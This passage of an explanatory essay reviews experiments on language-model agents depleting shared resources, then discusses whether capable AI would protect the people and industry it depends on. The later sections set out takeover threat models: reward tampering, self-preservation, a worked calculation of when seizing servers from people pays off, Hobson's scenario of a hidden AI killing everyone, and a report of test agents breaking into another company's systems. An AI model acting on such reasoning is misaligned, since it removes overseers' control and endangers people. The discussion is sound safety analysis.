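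The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30. It follows a logistic rule, so it renews fastest when half full, the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Heavy use and deep discharge also cause slight wear, which lowers its capacity.

A user that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together need 11 kWh from the reserve. The researchers compare this with the most that the reserve can renew in one round:

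ρ = total need / peak renewal

The reserve can meet the whole need indefinitely if ρ is below 1, but if ρ is above 1, the agents must use less than they need or the reserve will shrink. The researchers varied ρ by changing only the renewal rate. At ρ = 1.2, for example, peak renewal is 9.17 kWh.

The shortage at ρ = 1.2 is small. The users need 11 kWh and the reserve can renew about 9, so they could sustain the reserve if each user cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night, a sixth of the most it can cut.

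In the prompt, each agent is asked to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use of the reserve will lower future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself, but no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents can't send messages, trade or see what the others took. Each run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know this, so they can't plan to use everything up in the last one.

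An agent sees only the current state of the reserve and its own battery, with no record of earlier rounds. If the reserve held 26 kWh last night and holds 24 kWh tonight, the agent sees only the 24 kWh.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each model played ten runs under each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs. In four conditions, ρ ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 and the models reasoned only briefly. The fifth repeated ρ = 1.2 with more reasoning, and the sixth combined ρ = 1.2 with faster renewal and higher demand.

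### Where the agents began to overdraw

The main measure is the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve is below half of its current capacity each night, as a share of that half, averaged over the 24 rounds. Nights when the reserve is above half count as zero. A reserve that stays at half of capacity for 12 rounds and is empty for the other 12 has a gap of 0.5.

| ρ | Peak renewal (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
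|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The change above ρ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. For each model, all ten runs at ρ = 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at ρ = 1.0. At ρ = 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs with brief reasoning effectively emptied the reserve (at most 0.5 kWh left at the end of a night). This happened on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. Under the logistic rule, an empty reserve does not renew, so only contributions from the agents could have refilled it. The reserve did not recover in any of these runs.

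As a result, each model at ρ = 1.2 used at least 93% of its expensive grid electricity in the second half of the run.

The good results at ρ = 0.8 and 1.0 are weak evidence of restraint, because the agents didn't need to hold back. At ρ = 1.0, agents that always drew everything they needed would have kept the reserve above the halfway level for all 24 rounds. By the end of GPT's and Grok's runs, however, wear had removed about 2.6% of the reserve's capacity, which lowered peak renewal from 11 kWh to about 10.7 while the need stayed at 11. A somewhat longer run might have produced a shortfall at ρ = 1.0 too.

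More reasoning clearly helped only Gemini. At ρ = 1.2, Gemini's average gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581. Both increases are small enough to be chance. Even with more reasoning, the average reserve fell below the halfway level for all three models.

### What patient users would have done

To find out whether depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what two kinds of ideal user would do with the same reserve. Both lose one point for each kilowatt-hour they buy from the grid and half a point for each kilowatt-hour of use they switch off. They get no points for the reserve itself, so they value it only for the electricity it can supply later.

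In one calculation, a planner chooses a single policy for all four users and maximizes their combined score. In the other, which the researchers call open access, each user maximizes its own score given what the others do, like the fleets in the fish war. The researchers ran both calculations with several discount factors. Service 14 rounds ahead counts about 49% as much as service tonight at a discount factor of 0.95, and about 23% as much at 0.90.

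With a factor of 0.95, both the planner and the self-interested users keep the reserve at or above the halfway level in every condition. When the self-interested users are less patient, they run it down, as the table of their reserve gaps shows.

| Discount factor | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.2 | ρ = 1.2, faster renewal and higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
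| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two main scarcity conditions, Grok's gaps nearly equal those of users with a discount factor of 0.90. Gemini's gaps fall between those of users with factors of 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's between those of users with factors of 0.91 and 0.92. Self-interest alone does not explain the depletion, because self-interested users who cared a little more about the future would have preserved the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the models impatient optimizers because the models behaved as though they gave too little weight to later rounds.

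That describes the results, not anything inside the models. The researchers mention limited planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews, and a failure to coordinate as possible causes, but they can't distinguish between these with their experiment.

A simple rule that takes no account of the future reproduces Grok's results almost exactly. Under this rule, each agent stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off and requests everything it still needs from the reserve. The study's equations then give a gap of 0.355 at ρ = 1.1 and 0.58 at ρ = 1.2, where the reserve empties in round 14. The figures are almost identical for users with a discount factor of 0.90, who seem to hardly hold back at all. Even less patient users could not do much worse, so this match doesn't show how impatient Grok was.

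The condition with faster renewal is further evidence against a fixed degree of impatience. Self-interested users with a factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193 there, because restraint brings benefits sooner when the reserve recovers quickly. The models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717. This result fits better with agents that only met each night's need, since they would not have responded to the faster renewal.

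Grok's agents did eventually cut their electricity use. After the reserve ran out, the four users were about 110 kWh short over the rest of the run, but they bought an average of only 28 kWh from the grid, so they must have switched off roughly 80 kWh of use. If together they had switched off 2 kWh a night from the start, they would have given up at most 48 kWh and kept the reserve. Moxnes's reindeer managers also waited for visible damage before they cut back, though they could at least watch the lichen decline from year to year.

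The prompt's instruction to limit the demand each agent switches off may have contributed, because switching off a little demand early would have saved the reserve. The warning about future capacity gives agents a reason to draw less from the reserve, but it includes no figure for how much the group can safely take.

### How far the result reaches

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues limit their claims to this set-up. They used one prompt and groups of four identical models that could not communicate, and they did not test any remedy. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small models in their families, so they are a poor guide to what the largest models would do. The reserve is also simplified. A real battery does not fill faster because it is half full, and a real energy network has outside generators and limits on charging.

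The computed users are also limited in that they apply the same fractions every round, whatever the state of the reserve, and plan for an unlimited number of rounds, while the models played 24. The search for a stable outcome stopped once no user could gain more than about 5% by changing its policy alone, so a self-interested user with a factor of 0.95 might still gain slightly by overdrawing. The planner's result does not depend on that search, which makes it stronger evidence that the agents could have kept the reserve.

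The grid also makes exhaustion less serious than it was for the reindeer. An agent that has drained the reserve can still buy electricity, which is a substitute in the first section's sense. This is expensive and lowers its score, but the agent keeps operating.

### Talking, and being told how to think

The ban on communication may have made the energy reserve harder to preserve. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four best-performing models, which then overused the resource by 22% more. When the agents could talk, more than half of their messages were negotiation, and they usually agreed on a catch that the stock could sustain.

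Such agreements are fragile. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle on a level of fishing before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximize its own profit. Only 33% of runs with the newcomer lasted 12 months, compared with 53% without it. In one of the runs that survived, the newcomer caught a lot at first but cut back after the others talked to it.

Prompts can partly make up for missing foresight. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups lasted four months longer on average. They took the idea from moral philosophy, where people judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. But the sentence also told the agents the safe limit, which they had often failed to work out, and knowing that limit may have helped them more than the moral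 question did.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, showed that agents can preserve a stock without talking. They ran GovSim with no communication and changed only the reasoning steps in each agent's prompt. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, five copies of a Qwen3.5 model survived an average of 27% of the 12 months. The new prompt had each agent work out whether the others were drawing on the same resource and whether anything one agent took was lost to the rest. If both were true, the agent was to divide the resource into shares and take only its own. Survival rose to 85%.

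They also tried prompts that told each agent to predict what the others would do. One lowered survival to 16%, while two others raised it to 32% and 47%. An agent that expects the rest to harvest heavily may decide to harvest first. This complicates a 2024 finding by Piatti and colleagues that models better at reasoning about the other agents kept the resource going for longer. Those models were also more capable in general, which may explain the connection.

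Telling agents how they feel about each other has a less reliable effect. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to GovSim prompts about whether the agents liked, trusted or listened to one another. Groups with wholly positive relations generally preserved the resource better than groups with wholly negative ones. But compared with prompts without these statements, positive relations improved results for some models and worsened them for others.

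### Laws that the agents write

Fishers in Alanya kept their fishery going by making their own rules. Rehm (2026) gave language models the same opportunity in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents share a GovSim lake, and each needs 7 fish a round. An agent that falls short uses its savings and leaves the game permanently when they run out. After fishing, the agents may propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tests each proposal and reports what it would do before the agents vote. Laws that pass take effect automatically and can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member.

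Rehm tested eight models, running each one five times under every condition. When the lake could easily feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Laws did not clearly help when food was scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell until it could yield only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but short of the 35 that all five needed. Only 2.5% of the groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of those without laws did.

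Across all three levels of scarcity, 17% of the agents' proposals would have visibly expelled a named agent, but only 1.6% of these drastic remedies passed. Rehm then put one real law to many votes, varying how it took effect and what the voters saw. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis.

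In the harshest version, letting the models reason at greater length raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all eleven successful groups had fewer than five agents. Giving the group a treasury of 100 fish at the start raised the rate by the same amount, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five agents because they passed laws to share out the stored fish. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the rate only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

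*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) proposes a milder institution, in which agents elect a leader. According to Rehm, the leader guides the discussion but each agent still chooses its own catch, so nobody can enforce the result of the discussion.

### Kings and crowds

A leader who can take more than the others is much more dangerous to the stock. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120. In one version, all four choose at once, and each may take up to $30. In another, three choose first, then a "boss" sees what they took and may also take up to $30. In a third, a "king" chooses last and may take everything left.

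| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Each case had only five runs, so small differences mean little, but the overall decline is clear.

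Borah's scoring makes restraint among equals fairly easy. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, but it also earns a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. Taking another $3 earns it $1 but costs it 75 cents in the same round, so its net gain is only 25 cents. This may be why even GPT-4o-mini kept the pool going among equals, although many models failed at GovSim.

A king gains little by taking everything. If the other three leave $75, the king earns $25 by taking it all and $18.75 by leaving it. Taking the extra $6.25 ends the game and forfeits every later payment. GPT-4o-mini as king still took 96% of what remained, and the pool collapsed in the first round. This looks more like a failure to think ahead than a calculated choice to profit, like the one Clark's whale owner made.

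Large groups weaken the incentive to hold back even when nobody has special power. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small models write strategies in advance, which let them run games with up to 256 players. In their resource game, the stock is divided into equal shares, and a restrained player takes half of its share while a greedy player takes the full share. When the stock starts full, one greedy player lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four but by less than 1% in a group of 64. In both groups, the greedy player takes twice as much as each restrained player.

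Willis and colleagues simulated 512 people who each use an AI assistant, can make it selfish or public-spirited, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the larger groups, selfish assistants took over and everyone ended up with poor results. This resembles natural selection more than planning. The shared stock can suffer even if no assistant is short-sighted, because people copy the strategies that beat their neighbours'. Willis and colleagues also cite a real case, in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down.

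### One agent with no rivals

An agent can overuse a resource even when it has no competitors. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on several simple tasks, each with ten trials of 100 steps. In one task, a single agent harvested food that grew back. One model took too much and slowed the regrowth, though it never emptied the supply. The other let the food build up to its maximum and then took less than it could have.

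The more striking failures came in tasks with two goals. In one task, the agent had to keep two randomly drifting quantities near their targets, and its score fell if either went too high or too low. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began raising one quantity by 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. In another task, more of either good was always better, but each extra unit was worth less than the last. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort fairly evenly at first, then put everything into one good from step 11 on.

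These agents usually began well but rarely recovered after going wrong. Some trials went well to the end, but the published examples are selected failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. An explicit hint to balance the two goods helped a great deal but did not prevent every failure.

The cause is again uncertain. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the same tests, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. They also suggest that models fall back on maximizing one thing without limit when confused. Copying can't explain what happened to the energy reserve, because those agents saw no record of their earlier actions.

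Among these single-agent tasks, only the food task let the agent exhaust something it depended on, and neither model did. The tests are therefore better evidence that a model can lose track of a goal than that a model left alone will destroy what it depends on.

### Does capability help?

More capable models did better in the original GovSim because a model has to calculate that a 60-tonne catch is too large before it can deliberately avoid it. Gemini's improvement with the energy reserve and the results of longer reasoning in Rehm's harshest game also suggest that some groups fail because they do not plan far enough ahead.

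But the improvement is not reliable. Extra reasoning had no clear effect on GPT or Grok in the energy experiment. In Borah's game, GPT-5 took exactly the sustainable amount among equals but failed in every run with a king, while the older GPT-4o succeeded in all five. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite experiments where stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and others where capable models failed to cooperate even when they had nothing to lose by it.

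These results are consistent with each other if capability mainly helps an agent predict the effects of its choices. Such foresight is enough to prevent overuse when the agent bears most of the resulting loss, as a sole owner does. When others bear the loss, a capable agent may predict just as accurately that taking more will benefit it, and the outcome then depends on its goals and the rules it works under. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because no single experiment varied both capability and who bears the loss while keeping everything else the same.

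Most of the models in these experiments were small or old by late 2026. The strongest current models can probably do the arithmetic of a GovSim lake easily, so if one of them failed, we would learn more about its goals or its expectations of others than we did from the failures of 2024.

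## Would a capable AI protect the people and industry it runs on?

The agents in the lake and energy games lost only points when they drained a reserve, but an AI system that ruined its power supply would stop running. If it ruined the factories that make its spare parts, it would stop once enough parts had failed, so it seems to have a selfish reason to look after those factories and the people who work in them.

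One of the main arguments that AI is dangerous also rests on self-interest. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, including survival and resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. An agent seeking survival and resources might maintain a power station, but it might also seize the station from its owners or scrap it for metal.

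### An agent that takes whatever it can use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's idea into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent shares out its resources, such as energy, materials or technology, among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are possible there. Each action changes the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent chooses the plan with the highest utility:

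U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ measures how much the agent values that state. If Uᵢ is the same for every state, the agent is indifferent to the region.

Suppose the agent can act in such a region in a way that recovers all the resources it puts in and yields extra. If the extra resources let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than any difference the region's state could make to its utility.

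Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and leaves a useless X. The agent can spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose people live in region H, which contains 1111, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which contains 0000.

| Bits burned in H | Bits burned in A | 1s in A at the end |
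|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that is indifferent to H burns all of it. If the agent values each 1 in H more than half as much as a 1 in A, it leaves H as it is. But this suits the people only if they want 1111. If they preferred 0101, an agent that valued 1s in H would flip or burn almost every 0 there. So an agent can care about a region without treating it as its inhabitants would like.

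In this model, the agent trades with people only while it gains more from trade than it would from force. Having more energy available elsewhere doesn't protect people either, because the agent can take that energy and theirs too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, so an agent would need a reason to leave the land alone.

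The model can include a power station that the agent keeps running for electricity. But utility depends only on the final state, and the agent stops when its plan is complete, so it loses no utility by burning the station at the end. The result therefore depends on the agent knowing exactly what it needs and for how long. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real agent could compute the best plan, and that their agent is not part of the world it acts on.

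### Neyer's objection

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, argued that these simplifications matter more than they seem to. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the model but objects to three of its assumptions:

- The agent has complete knowledge of the universe.
- The agent owns resources but is not made of them.
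- Resources never decay.

Neyer thinks each assumption is harmless by itself. For example, an agent that knew everything could plan for decay. Problems arise when all three assumptions are false. A real AI system consists of chips, cables, pumps and power supplies, and it learns about the world through sensors. Any of these parts may break. To replace a burnt-out processor, the system needs technicians, a manufacturer and the international trade that supplies them.

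Such an agent has to work out where it ends and the rest of the world begins. It passes up usable resources if it draws the boundary too widely, and may dismantle something it needs if it draws it too narrowly. Suppose it wants to scrap 100 factories, and each has an independent 1% chance of being essential to it. Scrapping any one of them looks fairly safe, but the chance that at least one is essential is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so scrapping them all would probably destroy the agent.

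A larger agent has more parts to monitor and more dependencies to trace, so growth adds to the risk. Making copies is also risky, because two copies in different data centres may disagree and each conclude that the other is damaged. Neyer infers that the safest plan is to support the other complex agents nearby, including people. An AI might be "extremely gentle because it doesn't want to kill itself accidentally".

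This argument depends on the agent having no safe way to find out what it needs. If it could close each factory for a month and watch the effects, it could identify many of the essential ones without much danger. But it would miss any factory whose loss takes years to show, as the loss of lichen did on St. Matthew.

### Replacement, automation and coercion

Donald Hobson, who commented on Neyer's essay, accepted that an AI might be fragile at first but thought it would soon fix that by adding spare components, learning to repair itself and ending its reliance on chips made by people. In one of Hobson's scenarios, the AI hides, earns money by selling computer games and sets up a small robotics company. Once its robots can build more robots without help, it kills everyone. The robots could be ten times slower than human workers, because a delay of even a million years matters little to an agent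 with plans for the whole cosmos.

Hobson also saw a contradiction in Neyer's agent, which relies on people with quite different goals yet fears an exact copy of itself. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly thought that an AI would trust its copies far more than it trusted the rest of the world. Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, replied that copies with different experiences may come to disagree. An AI checking whether a copy still shared its goals would face much the same problem as people trying to align AI.

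Neyer replied to Ngo that people are efficient and hard to replace. A human body uses about 90 watts, repairs itself and consists of common materials, whereas getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably had proved very hard at Google. An advanced AI could probably solve such problems, but it would have to use energy and materials that could have gone towards its goal, and it would risk its own destruction to replace a supply chain that already worked. Hobson countered that people are less efficient than they look. Crops capture about a tenth as much of the sun's energy as solar panels do, and people take years to train and cause trouble when badly treated.

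Ngo thought Neyer had a good argument against an AI "suddenly killing humans", but not against one gradually automating their work. People may not always be the cheapest workers, and automation also reduces their power over the future, which would suit an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs. Ngo added that many rulers who needed cheap labour had enslaved people instead of treating them gently.

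Neyer welcomed the point about automation, because it implies that even a hostile AI would keep people alive until it could replace them. Meanwhile, people could watch for warning signs, such as a sealed data centre that repairs all its own machines and needs only discarded electronics from outside. Neyer agreed that enslavement was a risk but doubted an AI could manage it without a single world government, since people in countries that stayed free would attack its hardware. The historical support for this argument is only weak, because free states and slave states have traded with each other for decades.

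A weaker version of Neyer's argument still holds after these replies. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them working as long as replacing them would cost more or be riskier. Forecasts of when that will change differ widely. Until then, the reason covers only the people whose work the AI needs, directly or indirectly, and it doesn't require the AI to treat them well.

### When the risk of shutdown makes an agent reckless

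An agent that can be destroyed is not always cautious. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analysed agents that maximize reward with a limited budget. Bad results reduce the budget, and the agent stops for good when the budget reaches zero.

In one example, the budget is a user's remaining patience with an AI assistant, which is down to 10 points. The assistant can choose between three replies.

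| Reply | Good result | Bad result | Average change | Average if it can lose only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request for more detail | +1 (always) | none | 1 | 1 |
| Short answer | +10 (90%) | −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) | −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

Giving the short answer is best for the user on average. But if only one round remains, the assistant does best with the very detailed answer, because it can lose no more than its last 10 points, and the user bears the other 90 points of the loss.

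If 1,000 rounds remain, each worth about 7 points, a 5% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of about 350 points. The assistant would do better to give up about 66 points by asking for more detail for 11 rounds, until it had enough reserve to survive a bad short answer.

Neyer's AI is therefore gentle only if it has a long future to protect. If its developers were about to replace it, it would have little to lose from a risky plan, however much the plan harmed everyone else. That case would fail the third condition from the first section, that the optimizer itself must bear enough of the loss.

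### Supports that the proxy leaves out

Neyer's agent suspects that it depends on things it doesn't understand, but a system that pursues a proxy may not consider such things at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level.

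Their first theorem concerns a robot that keeps improving its proxy until the world settles into a final state. In that state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each.

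| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers benefit at first, so they would find the early results reassuring. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the final state is worse than any level they choose. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

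The first proof works only if cutting any omitted attribute makes room for more of the proxy. That isn't true of a support, because cutting it also reduces what the system can produce. Whether the system spares a support then depends on whether it knows this.

Suppose an AI manages a data centre with 100 staff, and the owner scores the AI on how much computing it sells. Seventy people operate the machines, 20 maintain the power supply and 10 train new technicians. Each operator produces one unit of computing a year. The AI correctly predicts that removing one of the 20 power workers would cut output by 5%, so it leaves them alone. It does not account for training's contribution to output, so it moves the 10 trainers to operating machines. Skilled technicians then retire with nobody trained to replace them, and output per operator falls by 10% a year.

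| Year | Power workers | Output with training | Output without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 72 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 20 | 70 | 52 |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 31 |

An AI could protect its data centre's power supply perfectly for ten years while the rest of the data centre declines. This could happen without bad intentions, and good results in the first two years could seem to confirm the AI's decision to prioritise the power supply.

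If the AI suspected that training mattered, it might act differently. Over ten years, closing the school gains 100 units if training is useless and loses about 179 if it isn't. An AI that had to decide permanently should therefore keep the school if it put the chance that training mattered above 36%. If it could reopen the school at any time, it could also close it as an experiment, provided it recognized the cause of the decline before the last good teacher left.

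Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the robot keep everything outside the proxy at its present level, or that people update the proxy as conditions change. Keeping everything else constant would have saved the training school, but that is hard when nobody has a full list of what matters. Updating the proxy works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from intervening.

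### Securing a support by controlling it

An AI that does know what it depends on may prefer to own it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that learns to tamper with its reward by taking over the mechanism that delivers it and giving itself the maximum. The system would then have a reason to preserve itself and gain power and resources, so that the reward continues. The paper cites a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximizing reward, if it is feasible.

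A capable AI needs electricity and working chips, so it has good reason to protect power stations and chip factories. But the people who run them can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues argue that it may be rational for the AI to end its dependence on people and then prevent them from disabling it, in the extreme case by killing them all. If it still needed human labour because robots were not good enough, it could pay people, influence political leaders or hack infrastructure.

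This choice depends on how patient the AI is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 1 a year. While people control its servers, there is a 5% chance each year that they will permanently end the reward. If the AI tries to take control, it has a 30% chance of failing and getting nothing. If it succeeds, the yearly risk falls to 1%. The table gives the expected total reward, weighted by the discount factor.

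| Discount factor | Leave people in control | Try to take control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 70 |

Patience makes a fishery's owner more likely to preserve the stock, but in this case it makes the AI more likely to seize the servers. The servers and power stations may survive either way, but if the AI seizes them, the people who ran them lose control of them and perhaps much more.

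Bengio and colleagues doubt that a bargain between people and AI would last. They note that a predator would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction, but that many species have disappeared because they lacked this protection. They think AI is more like an invasive species, because developers design it to do what people now do. The bargain could hold while neither side was sure of winning a conflict, but it would probably end once the AI could take over.

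This argument has two main premises. The first is that the system cares about its future reward above everything else. Ordinary training counts only the rewards within an episode, as explained in the section on reward hacking, so a system would have to come to care about later rewards in some other way. The second is that taking control is safer for the system than continuing to rely on people. If the takeover in the example had only a 10% chance of success, even an AI that didn't discount the future at all would do better to leave people in charge.

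### How much power would an agent seek?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether advanced AI would pursue power so single-mindedly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

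The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its supporters often defend only the first. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure he would get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI could likewise value power without sacrificing everything else for it.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) applies this to the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. In the toy universe, the weight on the human region is an input, and designers could set it high. They might also tell the AI to ignore any plan that people would probably judge catastrophic. This is a fair objection to what the theorems prove, though designers have not found a reliable way to give a real AI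 the values they choose. A high weight also wouldn't help people who wanted 0101.

The 2026 paper focuses on a later theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed, roughly, that most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more options open. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leads to three. If each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, shutting down is best only a quarter of the time.

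Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. With 97 such states and three others, the same counting favours Dreamland 97% of the time. This implies either that designers can make AI safe by offering it harmless options, or that counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what a trained agent will do. Thorstad favours the second conclusion because developers do not choose an agent's values at random.

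Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It answered that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that language models can recognize a terrible reading of an instruction, but it is weak evidence of how they act. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests broke into another company's systems in pursuit of a test score. That break-in was much less extreme than seeking permanent control of humanity, so it doesn't establish the third claim either.

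*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes the claim that power is useful for many goals. It concludes that the claim contains some truth but may not predict much, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

If Thorstad is right, we have less reason to expect AI to attack people, but also less reason to expect it to protect them out of self-interest. Neyer's gentle agent and Bengio and colleagues' dangerous one both go to great lengths to keep themselves running. An AI with only a mild interest in survival might neither attack people nor protect them to survive, and its treatment of them would depend on what else it valued.

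### Selection without a plan

Some researchers worry about a process that does not require a power-seeking agent. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has built on work by Forrest Landry to develop an argument called substrate-needs convergence. It concerns AI that is already self-sufficient, meaning it can maintain and copy itself without people.

Such a system would consist of a vast number of changing parts, hardware and software. Some would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that produced more parts like them, and those would become more common whether or not anyone planned it. The conditions that suit machines differ from those people need. Machines have no use for oxygen or farmland, for example. Ellen argues that no control system could detect and correct all the effects of so many parts, so over time the machines would make the Earth unliveable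 for people.

In this argument, the optimizer preserves what it depends on very well, and people suffer because it no longer depends on them. While machines still need human workers, the same selection should favour machines that keep those workers alive and productive, much as it favoured myxoma strains that let rabbits live long enough to infect more mosquitoes.

The main objection is that machines need not evolve as living things do. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection requires small inherited differences. A designer could prevent these by encrypting a machine's building instructions so that any copying error would make them useless. Ellen answers that exact copying protects the instructions but doesn't control everything the machines do to their surroundings. AI that keeps learning would also keep changing after it was copied.

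Selection also has to be faster than correction. Suppose one machine in a million has a harmful variation that makes it spread 1% better per generation. If nothing stops them, machines with the variation will be as common as all the others combined after about 1,400 generations. But if inspectors find and remove 2% of them per generation, the variation will die out. Ellen's conclusion requires that no inspection system could ever keep up, however capable the AI running it. This very strong claim needs more support than the general observation that control has limits.

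Selection can also work through people's choices, without any copying errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries already favours AI that is more autonomous. This could produce systems that outcompete people, even if no developer wanted that.

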